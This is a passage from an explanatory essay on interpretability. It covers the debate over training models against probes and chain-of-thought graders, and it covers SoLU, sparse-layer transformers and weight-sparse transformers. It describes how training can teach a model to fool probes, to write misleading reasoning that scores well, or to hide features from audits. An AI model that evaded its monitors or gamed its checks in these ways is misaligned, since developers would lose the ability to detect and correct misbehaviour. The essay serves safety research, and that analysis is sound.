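Many people who work on AI safety think that nobody should train models this way, however well it works on hallucinations. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), which gave this view its slogan, argues that developers should train on a model's final output and never on the method that produced it or on the technique they use to inspect that method. They use that technique to detect misbehavior, and training on it teaches the model to defeat it. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same point in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

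The forum post *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* made this charge against Goodfire after the company published a broader plan for steering training with interpretability tools. Read literally, the rule also forbids the hallucination experiment, because its reward comes from probes. The reason for the rule may or may not apply when the probes read a frozen copy of the model.

Byrnes accepts the rule for straightforward training of language models, but he argues more narrowly that the danger arises when the reward directly changes what the interpretability tool reads. His counterexample is human compassion. On his account, the brain generates a reward based on what a person believes about a friend's happiness or suffering, so it in effect reads those beliefs. But beliefs and desires are learned in different ways, and wanting a friend to be well doesn't directly make anyone believe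 that she is. Language models lack this division, because the same weights hold what a model represents as true and what it tends to do. A frozen copy is a crude substitute for the division. It protects what the probes read by preventing the copy from learning, which may become a problem if the student learns to write things that the copy cannot interpret.

In Goodfire's essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), chief scientist Tom McGrath concedes that naive training against a probe breaks the probe, but argues that the details matter and that a good method avoids "fighting backprop" (backpropagation computes the gradient). *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* explains why this might work. Training tends to take the easiest route to a better score. The detector has to be extremely robust if fooling it is the only way to score well, but if there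 is also an honest way, the detector only has to be harder to fool than the honest way is to learn.

In the hallucination task, Gemma could easily earn reward honestly, because when it tried to retract a false claim, it already did so properly more than half the time. A model rewarded for finishing a programming task it cannot do has no honest way to earn that reward, so success with factual corrections is weak evidence of how reliable a probe for cheating would be in that setting.

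The same post objects that the rule holds internals to a stricter standard than anything else. All training optimises an imperfect measure of what the developer wants, and the post's author sees no fundamental reason to accept measures of behaviour but forbid measures of internals. Some things might even be better specified through internals, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. One commenter adds that reward models, which developers have long used to train assistants, are often little more than a linear probe on a network's last layer.

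But another comment in that discussion raises the opposite worry about rewards. A penalty that runs through a probe will mostly break that one probe, but a model that learns from rewards might pick up a general habit of thinking in ways that probes don't detect, which would be worse. This is a guess. The original probe still worked in Fel and colleagues' reward experiments, which is some evidence against it, but that doesn't show that other probes would still work.

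### Keeping an independent test

The objection that seems hardest to answer is that training on a model's internals leaves developers nothing further to inspect, whether or not a particular probe breaks. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before its answer), and one who trains on that too can still check the internals. After training on the internals as well, the developer can't tell whether bad behaviour that seems to disappear has really gone. Critics in the comments on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* therefore call for a detector that is held out of training. One of them also expects companies to adopt any useful method until somebody proves that it hides misbehaviour, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

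OpenAI already follows a rule of this kind for chains of thought. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, the company says it aims not to grade them in reinforcement learning, because a model might learn to write misleading reasoning to score well. The rule is easy to break by accident. Automated graders could see the chains of thought in some of OpenAI's training runs, and Anthropic, which develops Claude, has made the same mistake. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the safety research group Redwood Research examined OpenAI's evidence that the accident had done no damage and mostly agreed with the company's analysis.

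Goodfire proposes using some interpretability tools for training and reserving others for testing. Training tools run at every step, so they must use little compute. A final test happens once, so it can use tools that need more, such as language models that learn to answer questions about another model's activations. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, two of the company's leaders also accept that their techniques are immature and probably shouldn't be used on today's most advanced models.

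Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, would permit such a division under a narrower rule than Mowshowitz's. His rule lets developers train on a measure of a model's internals as long as they keep other measures for validation and don't train on anything remotely similar to those. Deciding what counts as similar is difficult.

Two measures can be correlated because they have the same blind spots. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, a second detector lowered the chance that a passing model is flawed from 5% to 0.6%. But if the second detector shares many of the first's blind spots, it might pass 60% of the 50 models that are still flawed after training. Then 30 flawed models and about 900 sound ones pass, and the chance falls only to 3.2%.

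Measures can also be correlated in that training against one damages the other, even if they make quite different mistakes at the start. Two probes on different layers might disagree about which examples are hard but rely on the same underlying signal, so a model that moves the signal defeats both. Comparing their errors on the original model would not reveal this. A developer would have to train against one probe and then test whether the other still works, which requires trustworthy labels for the trained model. Goodfire acknowledges that its own proposal has a related limit, because the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how networks represent information, and a model that violated it could evade them all at once.

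*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* expresses most concern about methods that periodically retrain the probe, because they push the model to become hard to probe at all, whereas a fixed probe only pushes it to evade one way of being read. A commenter replies that a model that has escaped a linear probe by moving its signal may keep moving it in linear ways, so that each new probe works as well as the last. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* also warns against repeated training, comparing many rounds to natural selection, in which the bad behaviours that hide best survive. It would allow a single round if the developer keeps the earlier version of the model for evaluation. Evaluating that version can show what was wrong before the training, but not whether the training fixed it.

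## An activation function designed for readable neurons

A developer can leave all detectors out of training and instead try to make the network itself easier to read. In an early attempt at Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022, *Softmax Linear Units*) changed a language model's activation function in the hope that more of its neurons would each respond to a single feature.

The researchers trained their models only to predict text. The loss did not depend on safety or a monitor, so a model could not lower it by evading inspection. Even so, there is some evidence that part of the information ended up in places the researchers weren't examining.

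### Making neurons compete

The activation function is the function that a neuron applies to its weighted sum. Many language models use GeLU, which is approximately *x* · σ(1.7*x*). It acts on each neuron separately, leaving large positive sums almost unchanged and bringing large negative ones close to zero.

The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, makes the neurons in a layer compete:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

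Here *x* is the list of sums for all the neurons in the layer. The fraction is the softmax, which turns the list into positive shares that add up to 1. Because the shares depend on exponentials, the largest sums take most of the total. SoLU multiplies each neuron's sum by its share, so a strongly active neuron suppresses the others.

Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with layers of four neurons (outputs rounded):

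| Pattern | Sums before SoLU | Activations after SoLU |
|---|---|---|
| Feature held in one neuron | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0, 0) |
| Feature spread evenly over four | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) |
| Two large sums and two small ones | (4, 1, 4, 1) | (2, 0, 2, 0) |

SoLU passes a feature held in one neuron through almost unchanged, but it shrinks a feature spread evenly over several. A feature that puts 1 on each of four neurons comes out at 0.25 on each, whereas GeLU would give about 0.85. If the feature puts 1 on each of a hundred neurons, SoLU reduces it to 0.01 on each. Later layers therefore receive a much clearer signal if each feature has its own neuron.

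In preliminary experiments, SoLU seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but models using it performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. One would expect this if superposition is useful, because a network that must give each feature its own neuron can represent fewer features.

### What LayerNorm brought back

Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding an operation called LayerNorm directly after SoLU. LayerNorm subtracts the activations' average from each activation, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies some learned constants. They added it because they thought the activations might be badly scaled for training.

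In models with 10 million to 50 billion weights, SoLU with LayerNorm always performed like an ordinary model 0.95 to 1.05 times the size, and training slowed by less than 1%. Results on particular tasks were also similar, although SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia questions. The researchers still read the neurons before LayerNorm, but the rest of the network received only LayerNorm's output.

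LayerNorm can undo the suppression. If every activation in a list is ten times smaller, the standard deviation that LayerNorm divides by is ten times smaller too, so the output is the same. The table shows what both steps do to three patterns.

| Pattern | Input | After SoLU, where researchers look | After LayerNorm, what the network uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature in one neuron | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
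| Feature spread over four | (1, −1, 1, −1) | (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| Both at once | (5, −1, 1, −1) | (4.89, 0.00, 0.02, 0.00) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.57, −0.58) |

Someone reading the activations after SoLU would see one strong neuron in the first row and only weak activity in the second. LayerNorm then gives the two patterns the same overall size and restores the spread-out feature to its exact original values. It would not restore the paper's own example, (1, 1, 1, 1), which would become all zeros because LayerNorm subtracts the average and all four values are equal.

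In the third row, the spread-out feature has almost disappeared from the final output, which is nearly the same as in the first row. This fits Elhage and colleagues' hypothesis that SoLU creates two tiers of features. Features with their own neurons dominate whenever they are present. Spread-out features have a large effect only when no feature with its own neuron is active, because LayerNorm then scales them up. Elhage and colleagues describe the spread-out features as "smuggled" through the activation function, but the word doesn't imply any intention. Training led the model to use weak activations because they helped it predict text.

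The algebra also shows that some of the suppression is only apparent. The denominator of the softmax is the same for every neuron in the layer, so LayerNorm cancels it:

$$\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(x)) = \text{LN}(x\,e^{x})$$

A model that used *x e<sup>x</sup>* in place of SoLU would behave identically, but a researcher would read 2.72 instead of 0.44 on the first neuron in the second row of the table. Dividing by the total makes a spread-out pattern look faint, but the network can use it just as well. The exponential in the numerator does affect the network, because it magnifies large sums relative to small ones in the same layer.

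SoLU and GeLU models perform almost equally well on ordinary tasks, but their internal representations differ. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) showed this by feeding the output of one model's early layers into the other's later layers through a linear map. Predictions were consistently worse when SoLU layers fed into GeLU layers than when GeLU layers fed into SoLU layers. The experiment doesn't show what the weak activations contain.

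### The blinded study

To measure readability, Elhage and colleagues compared SoLU models (with LayerNorm) to ordinary models at five sizes, from 1 to 64 layers. They drew 60 neurons at random from each of the ten models. Three of the researchers judged the neurons without knowing which model each came from.

For each neuron, the evaluator typically saw 20 passages that strongly activated it, with the tokens highlighted by activation strength. The evaluator had one to two minutes to find a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. If the evaluator found one, the neuron counted as interpretable.

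In the models with up to 40 layers, about 35% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons passed. With 60 neurons in each group, the standard error of the difference is about nine percentage points at each model size. The gap appeared at all four sizes, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

At 64 layers the figures were 33% and 42%, a difference of about five neurons, which is compatible with no gain. The researchers suggest that neurons in the largest model may represent more sophisticated concepts that take longer than two minutes to recognise. SoLU may instead work less well in deep models. But the sample is too small to be sure that the gain shrank, since a fall from 25 points to 9 is only about one and a half standard errors.

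Another 60 neurons came from a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU. They scored about halfway between the ordinary neurons and the SoLU neurons. The evaluators read activations from before the LayerNorm, so the LayerNorm can only have had this effect by changing what the model learned.

One evaluator was less willing than the other two to ignore weak activations, and passed only about 20% of ordinary neurons but about 60% of SoLU neurons. The researchers cautiously mention that this could be a stronger result for SoLU. However, SoLU shrinks weak activations at the point where the highlighting was measured, so that evaluator would have had fewer faint highlights to object to, whether or not the network was using those activations.

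Blinding protected the study against favouritism but not against flaws in its measure. The evaluators saw few passages where a rule applied but the neuron didn't activate, so a neuron that responded to only some of the relevant cases could pass. The measure also wasn't fully held out. The researchers had pursued SoLU partly because its neurons looked more interpretable in early experiments, and the formal study repeated that kind of inspection more carefully.

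### Behind the strongest activations

Elhage and colleagues then looked at passages from across a neuron's range of activation, before and after LayerNorm. Neurons that had seemed interpretable responded to many more unrelated passages after LayerNorm, especially when they were slightly active.

One of the researchers checked this for a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right", particularly when they describe parts of the body. He sorted around 1,000 examples by whether they fitted that description. Among the weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after LayerNorm than before, as the researchers would expect if LayerNorm were restoring features that SoLU had suppressed. The check covered only one neuron and was not blinded, though they thought the effect too striking to be an artefact.

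They later added a caveat to the paper saying they had lost much of their confidence in the study's measure. It relies on a neuron's strongest activations, which show only whether the neuron is monosemantic when it is strongly active. They had hoped this would indicate whether the neuron is monosemantic in general, but further experiments made them more pessimistic, at least when someone tries to make the strong activations look clean. They now consider the measure a poor guide for designing monosemantic architectures.

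Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 for the word "left" and between 0.1 and 0.5 for a hundred unrelated things. Its 20 strongest examples will all contain "left", so it will pass a test based only on those examples. In an ordinary network, a neuron whose strongest activations all come from one feature may often respond mainly to that feature at weaker activations too. With SoLU, this can stop being true, because SoLU encourages one feature to dominate a neuron while LayerNorm keeps the weak activations useful.

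Goodhart's law applies here even though the loss contained no detector. The researchers changed the architecture in a way that affected how strong activations looked more than which features the network could store, and then judged the result by the strong activations. Unlike the penalty on a toxicity probe, the training did not push information away from what the researchers read.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from Anthropic, used a more demanding test. It sampled passages from across each unit's range of activation and scored how well an explanation fitted them. The median neuron in an ordinary one-layer model scored 0, meaning the annotator could not even suggest what it represented. The median score was 12 for units found by a sparse autoencoder, which splits a trained network's activations into a larger number of rarely active units.

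Even those units were less selective when weakly active. One responded to Arabic script, which made up 98% of the tokens where its activation was above 5 but only 25% of the tokens where it was barely active. Bricken and colleagues did not apply the test to SoLU models, so their results don't show what the 35% and 60% would have been on a better measure. They concluded from other experiments with sparse activations that changing the architecture could not produce fully monosemantic language models.

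Researchers are still uncertain how much SoLU models rely on the weak activations. Neel Nanda, who worked on SoLU, included the question in *200 COP in MI* (2023), a list of open problems in interpretability. Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023) tried to answer it in a hackathon project, *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*, using a one-layer SoLU model. They looked for neurons that were weakly active before LayerNorm but whose ablation after it did unusual damage to the model's predictions, and found no distinct group of them. They also looked for tokens where the layer mattered a great deal although no single neuron stood out. LayerNorm did not scale up the activations on these tokens more than on others.

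These results count somewhat against the hypothesis, but the test was weak. If a feature is spread thinly over hundreds of neurons, each one may matter little, so a search for important quiet neurons could miss the feature. Bagiński and colleagues also warn that they had not carefully checked their results and call the question unresolved.

The best evidence for hidden features may therefore be the performance figures. SoLU alone made performance much worse, and adding LayerNorm, which could restore superposition, eliminated the loss. Elhage and colleagues call this circumstantial evidence that superposition exists. The evidence is weaker because LayerNorm may also have helped by making training easier, which was why they added it.

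### Why they still considered it a gain

Despite all this, Elhage and colleagues regard SoLU as an improvement, because it let them understand many features they couldn't find before. They had made almost no progress on neurons in the early layers of ordinary models. In SoLU models they quickly found three that respond to the word "die", one each for German, Dutch and Afrikaans. Some other neurons respond to numbers only when the numbers are counts of people, and others help the model write out a word such as "stragglers" piece by piece.

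Some of these findings rest on more than the strongest examples. In a one-layer model, a neuron's output affects the next-token probabilities almost directly, so its weights show which tokens it makes more likely. One neuron appeared to respond to base64, an encoding that looks like random letters and digits. Its weights made fragments of random-looking text more likely and common English words less likely, which is separate evidence that fits this description.

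SoLU is therefore useful for finding examples of what language models represent, but it may be much less useful for showing that a model does *not* represent something. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the hidden features are harder to study than they would be in an ordinary model, and they warn that someone who looked only at the SoLU activations could wrongly believe they understood everything.

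Making neurons more readable could make a clean audit less informative, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose flawed models contain a feature that sound models lack, and an auditor who searches an ordinary network finds it 40% of the time when it is present. Every sound model passes and 60% of flawed ones do, so a sound model is about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a flawed one. Now suppose the auditor searches a SoLU model and finds the feature 80% of the time if it has its own neuron, but only 10% of the time if it is in the weak activations. If the feature is equally likely to be in either place, the ratio rises slightly, to 1.8. If it has only a 20% chance of having its own neuron, the ratio falls to 1.3.

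The less favourable case seems plausible for rare misbehaviour, because a feature that seldom helps to predict text is unlikely to get its own neuron. The auditor would also find many clear, well-labelled neurons, which might make the search seem more thorough than it was.

Readers expressed a similar worry when the paper came out. The forum post *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* includes a warning that interpretability methods have often convinced their inventors but later turned out to work less well than they seemed to. Some later work repeated the paper's main result without its qualifications. *Neuron to Graph* (2023), which automatically described neurons in a SoLU model, stated that such models have more neurons that represent a single feature. The blinded study had shown only that more neurons seemed to do so when someone briefly examined their strongest activations.

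SoLU never became standard, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that use it as uncommon. The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, lists the smuggling of features through LayerNorm as its main limitation. They infer that constraining one part of a network may leave the incentive for superposition intact, and they argue for constraining the whole network instead. That would close the route through LayerNorm, but training could still produce superposition by any other route the constraint permits.

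## Language models with sparse layers built in

SoLU only weakened small activations, so LayerNorm could scale them up again. Newer designs use TopK, which keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero. With K = 2, the list (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes (4, 0, 4, 0). Rescaling cannot recover the two small numbers, because any multiple of zero is zero.

Building sparsity into a layer removes one way for a model to remain hard to interpret, but a neuron that rarely fires may still represent several unrelated things. Information may also pass through parts of the network where the sparsity constraint doesn't apply.

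### Why a rarely active neuron can still be ambiguous

Bricken and colleagues tried several sparse architectures before rejecting them. In some of the models they trained, only one neuron could be active at a time. This constraint rules out superposition, but they still found polysemantic neurons.

They explain this with a small example. A model sees four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token. It has a single neuron, which is either on or off. The loss is cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting text. It equals minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, and is measured in nats.

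If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time. Otherwise it divides its probability among three tokens, for a loss of ln 3. The average loss is ¾ × ln 3 = 0.82 nats. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has two candidates left and the average loss is ln 2 = 0.69 nats, so training favours the ambiguous neuron.

The two results are cases of one formula. If the neuron is on for a share *q* of the contexts, the average loss is

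$$L = \ln 4 - H(q), \qquad H(q) = -q \ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q)$$

and *H* is largest when *q* is one half. The loss depends on how often the neuron fires, but not on whether the contexts it fires for have anything in common. Pairing A with B is exactly as good as pairing A with C.

The result depends on using cross-entropy. Suppose the loss were instead the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the truth, summed over the four tokens. A neuron that fires only for A would give a loss of 0 a quarter of the time and ⅔ otherwise, which averages ½. A neuron that fires for A and B would always give a loss of ½, so training would not favor either neuron. Bricken and colleagues note this exception for squared error, which they use to train sparse autoencoders.

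The example also depends on neurons being scarce. With three neurons, of which at most one can be active, each can represent one context, and having none active can represent the fourth. The loss is then zero, so giving a neuron several meanings can't lower it. The argument therefore shows that sparsity isn't sufficient for one meaning per neuron, but not how close a very wide sparse layer could come. Real text contains far more distinct contexts than any layer has neurons, so extra width would probably reduce the pressure to give neurons several meanings without removing it.

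### Ways around a sparse layer

The recent designs are all transformers, the standard kind of language model. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer updates these numbers in two steps. Attention adds information from earlier tokens, and then a block of neurons called the MLP processes each token separately and adds its output. Information the MLP doesn't use stays in the stream and can still reach later layers.

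*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) applies TopK inside the MLP. Only 8 of the MLP's 8,192 neurons are active for any token, so a reader can list everything it contributed. But attention and the residual stream are unrestricted, so a network could carry a poorly labelled feature from one layer to another without any of the sparse neurons representing it.

*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) introduced the ParityTransformer, which restricts the input to each MLP. Before each MLP, a bottleneck approximates the residual stream as a sum of 48 directions chosen from roughly 33,000, and the MLP receives only that sum. Storing so many learned directions for every layer would take a lot of memory, so a formula generates each direction from its index number, as a pattern of plus and minus signs. Any two directions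 are nearly at right angles. The directions are fixed, and the network learns only which features to assign to them.

Mack and colleagues point out that the MLP has no hidden inputs, since a feature missing from the 48 cannot affect what the MLP computes. This guarantee doesn't extend to attention, which still reads the full residual stream. They also tried a bottleneck before attention. The loss was similar, but the features seemed harder to interpret, so they left attention unrestricted.

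*TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025) uses a more comprehensive design. It applies TopK to the hidden state that one layer passes to the next, keeping 64 of 1,024 or 2,048 numbers per token. On that description, a feature can get past a sparse layer only if it is among the 64. However, the last two layers remain dense, and performance depends on them. In an eight-layer model, making every layer sparse raised the perplexity (*e* to the power of the loss) from 14.7 to 19.4. Leaving the last two layers dense limited it to 16.1, avoiding about 70% of the increase. LayerNorm played a similar role in SoLU models.

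A unit that the sparse layer leaves active can still carry more information than its label describes, because it passes on a number rather than a yes or no. Mack and colleagues found that positive and negative values of the same ParityTransformer unit usually stood for unrelated concepts, so they count each unit as two features. This resolves that ambiguity, but finer distinctions within the positive values would be harder to notice.

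### What sparsity costs

The three designs pay for sparsity in different ways.

| | TopK language model | ParityTransformer | Sparse Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the sparse step is | Hidden state between layers | Input to each MLP | Neurons inside each MLP |
| Active units per token | 64 of 2,048 | 48 of about 33,000 | 8 of 8,192 |
| Parts left dense | Last two layers | Attention and residual stream | Attention and residual stream |
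| Largest model studied in detail | 24 layers, about 1 billion weights | 24 layers, 1.3 billion weights | 5 layers, stream of 256 numbers |
| Training text | Educational web pages | Educational web pages | Simple children's stories |
| Main cost | Perplexity of 11.6 instead of 9.3 | About 8 times the training cost for equal loss | 8 times as many MLP neurons for equal loss |

Takahashi and colleagues' largest model lost much more accuracy on two benchmarks than the few points they describe. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, accuracy fell from 64% to 33%. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, it fell from 37% to 28%. Guessing would give about 25% on either. Using a wider model didn't solve this problem. An eight-layer sparse model with 2,048 numbers in its hidden state had a lower (better) perplexity than a dense one with 1,024 (12.3 against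 14.7), yet scored 34% on ARC-Easy against the dense model's 50%. All of these accuracies may be unreliable, because the paper's appendix gives several different models identical results on all six benchmarks.

The ParityTransformer shows no such drop compared with a dense model of similar loss, and it scored 38.5% on HellaSwag against the dense model's 37.0%. But it needed 20 billion tokens of training text to reach that loss, while the dense model needed 3 billion. Each token also took 1.2 times as long to process, so training takes about 8 times as long, or about 14 times for a smaller version. Mack and colleagues compare this with an estimate of 100 to 1,000 times for models with sparse weights.

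Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 small models to measure how extra width can make up for sparsity. They fitted the formula

$$L(M,K) = 1.696\, M^{-0.038} K^{-0.015}$$

where *M* is the number of MLP neurons divided by the width of the residual stream, and *K* is the number of active neurons. To keep the loss constant, *M* must grow in proportion to *K*<sup>−0.4</sup>. Going from 64 active neurons to 8 therefore requires only about 2.3 times as many neurons in total. They see this as a possible route to larger interpretable models, though the formula comes entirely from five-layer models of children's stories.

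### How to score a neuron's readability

Takahashi and colleagues measure token entropy, which is how widely a neuron's activity is spread over the vocabulary. It was between 6 and 7 in their sparse models and mostly between 8 and 9.5 in the dense ones. A neuron that responded equally to about 670 tokens would have an entropy of 6.5, and one that responded equally to about 8,100 would have an entropy of 9.

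Such a fall in entropy is partly automatic. If only 64 of 2,048 units can be active at once, most units must be silent for most tokens, whether or not the tokens that do activate them are related. A neuron that responds equally to "apple", "Tuesday" and "bridge" has an entropy of just 1.1. To address this, the researchers also measured how widely similarity in meaning varies across all pairs of the tokens that activate a neuron most strongly. But this variation is also low if all the tokens are about equally unrelated, so a low value doesn't show that they are related either.

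As a causal check, the researchers increased the activation of single neurons that they had labelled by hand. When they turned up a "science" neuron, the model continued "Once upon a time" with a story about scientists. This shows that the neuron can push the output towards its label, but it doesn't rule out other uses for the neuron.

Automated interpretability scoring tests labels more directly, by asking a language model to use them. Korznikov and colleagues drew 100 neurons at random from the Sparse Transformer. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read the passages that activated each neuron most strongly and wrote a description of the neuron. It then received 20 new passages, ten that activated the neuron, chosen with a preference for strong activations, and ten that did not. It had to tell them apart using only the description. The score is the average accuracy, so guessing gives 0.5.

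The Sparse Transformer scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for a dense model with the same loss and 0.667 for a dense model with as many neurons. These differences are well outside the margins of error, and most of the gain comes from sparsity, since the gap remains large at equal width. The result is much better than the four-context argument might suggest. However, children's stories have a small vocabulary and few topics, so with 8,192 neurons per layer, ambiguity may rarely be worthwhile.

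A score of 0.866 still means 2.7 mistakes in 20. If GPT-4o-mini recognised all the silent passages, it missed more than a quarter of the active ones. Selecting strong activations more often also hides some ambiguity, as it did in the SoLU study. Suppose the "left" neuron from that study has an activation of 5 on 100 uses of the word, and 0.3 on 1,000 unrelated words. If the chance of selecting an example is proportional to its activation, about 6.25 of the ten active examples will contain "left". A judge that relies on the description "the word left" will get those right, along with the ten silent ones, for a score of 0.81, even though 91% of the words that activate the neuron are unrelated to "left". If every active example had an equal chance of selection, the score would be 0.55.

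The Sparse Transformer's neurons are probably not this bad. Korznikov and colleagues also examined 20 random neurons by hand, at several levels of activation, and found a specific concept for each. A few of their examples, though, become vague at low activation. One neuron responds most strongly to the colon or dash just before a surprise, as in "something they had never seen before:", but responds weakly to words such as "that", "in" and "it" in other positions.

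The ParityTransformer scored 0.796 on automated scoring, lower than two kinds of sparse autoencoder applied to an ordinary model, which scored 0.859 and 0.891. The details of the test differ, so these figures aren't comparable with the 0.866. By this measure, the features built into the model were harder to describe than those the autoencoders extracted afterwards.

Mack and colleagues reply that a good description of a feature isn't enough if the model doesn't use that feature. They cite studies in which sparse autoencoders scored almost as well on networks with random weights as on trained ones, and in which random features matched learned ones. A ParityTransformer's MLP has to use the features in its bottleneck. In their tests on three simple language tasks, changing a few of these features altered the model's answer more often than changing the same number of autoencoder features in a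 dense model.

The Sparse Transformer gives some independent support for this reply, because its active neurons are known exactly. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of one MLP and compared the directions it found with those the MLP's neurons write to the residual stream. The average similarity between a neuron's direction and its closest match was only 0.47, where 1 is perfect. A transcoder, which learns to predict the MLP's output from its input, reached 0.71. A tool applied from outside can therefore find a sparse description that reconstructs the activations quite well but doesn't match the network's own units.

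Reading a network's own units doesn't guarantee a complete account of its predictions either. In the Sparse Transformer, a median of 12 MLP neurons was enough to reproduce a single prediction, with attention left in place. For one sentence ending in "mirror", three neurons were enough. But when those three were ablated, the model still assigned the word 90% of its original probability, because it could reach the same answer in other ways.

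### How compression mixes features

Korznikov and colleagues used the same testbed to observe how readable units become unreadable. They trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the outputs of one sparse MLP with 8,192 neurons, and the copy was fairly accurate. They then measured which of the original neurons tended to be active at the same time as each neuron in the copy.

Each original neuron corresponded mainly to about 20 neurons in the copy, which accounted for 80% of the association. In the other direction, about 150 original neurons accounted for 80% of what activated a single neuron in the copy. These figures are roughly consistent, because the original has eight neurons for every one in the copy, and if each corresponds to 20, the average neuron in the copy corresponds to 160. One neuron in the copy combined features for body parts, verbs after "they", words like "again"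 and expressions of time.

The mixing followed a pattern. Each compressed neuron's weights resembled a weighted average of the weights of the neurons it had absorbed, with a similarity of 0.60, compared with 0.15 for a shuffled control. Features that often occurred together also tended to end up in the same places.

This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons can produce superposition in features learned from real sentences rather than designed by the experimenter. It doesn't show that ordinary language models became polysemantic in this way, since they never had a sparse original to compress. It also doesn't answer Bricken and colleagues' objection that cross-entropy can produce ambiguity even without superposition, because the copy was trained with squared error.

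### Adding sparsity to an existing model

Attention is the main part of the model that the two MLP designs leave unrestricted. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, made attention sparse in existing pretrained models instead of training new ones from scratch. They added a gate to every possible connection between two tokens and trained the model to open as few gates as possible while keeping its loss below a target.

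In OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, only 0.44% of the connections remained active, and the loss rose slightly, from 2.25 to about 2.29. In GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, 9 attention heads were enough to explain most of its behaviour on a copying task, down from 61. The MLPs and the residual stream stayed dense, so information can still pass through routes that the other designs restrict. Draye and colleagues warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations.

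### The danger of training for a high score

If a readability score is useful, developers may want to train for it. *MonoLoss* (2026) trains sparse autoencoders with a loss that includes a measure of how coherent each unit's meaning is. An automated interpretability score would be harder to use as a penalty, because it depends on a language model's written description, which has no convenient gradient. A developer could use the score as a reward instead, or train on a smoother substitute.

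Training could raise the score of the neuron for "left" without making the neuron more interpretable. Suppose training made its 1,000 weak activations ten times smaller, and a later layer learned to amplify them again. Then 94% of the active examples in the test would contain "left", and the score would rise from 0.81 to 0.97, but the neuron would still have the same unrelated functions. Training could also shift computation that is hard to describe into attention or a dense layer, where no one scores the units.

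These flaws matter less when researchers only report the score, because training then doesn't optimize the model to exploit them. But a score can influence a model without appearing in the loss. The ParityTransformer that Mack and colleagues scored was trained with two extra loss terms, one of which they had found to improve automated interpretability scores. Korznikov and colleagues chose their main model for being sparse and having few permanently inactive neurons, so their score of 0.866 is closer to a held-out measure.

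The score is still an average over 100 of about 41,000 neurons. If one neuron in 1,000 were involved in some hidden misbehaviour, a sample of 100 would have about a 10% chance of including any of them. One badly described neuron, scoring 0.5 instead of 1, would lower the average by at most 0.005.

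## Language models with almost all weights set to zero

Sparse layers limit how many units are active, but each unit can still connect to thousands of others. Gao and colleagues instead limited each neuron to a few dozen connections. They applied this limit to every weight matrix in the transformer, including the attention matrices, which the Sparse Transformer and the ParityTransformer leave dense.

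### Removing connections during training

The models are small. Most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, called channels. They learn to predict Python code that two of OpenAI's GPT-4 models wrote, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive.

As described earlier, each training step keeps only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The number kept falls steadily over the first half of training. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again, because the software still computes its gradient, but only if a single step makes its absolute value larger than that of one of the kept weights.

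When almost all weights must be zero, superposition uses up the few nonzero weights available. Suppose five neurons depend on whether the current token is inside a string. If one channel holds that feature, reading it takes five weights. If the network spreads the feature over ten channels, reading it takes fifty. A dense network has those weights anyway, but a sparse network has a fixed number of nonzero weights, so using more here leaves fewer for other computations.

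Limiting the number of nonzero weights also removes the advantage of the ambiguous neuron in Bricken and colleagues' example of four contexts. A neuron that fires for both A and B needs two incoming connections and two outgoing ones. Two neurons, one firing for A and the other for B, also need four connections in total, but they lower the loss from 0.69 to 0.35 nats. Researchers can add the extra neuron by widening the network without allowing more nonzero weights. Real contexts are harder to detect than A and B, however, so sharing a neuron may sometimes still save connections.

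Gao and colleagues also make activations sparse, but only mildly, with about 1 in 4 nonzero. Some sparsity helped, but too much worsened the trade-off between performance and readability.

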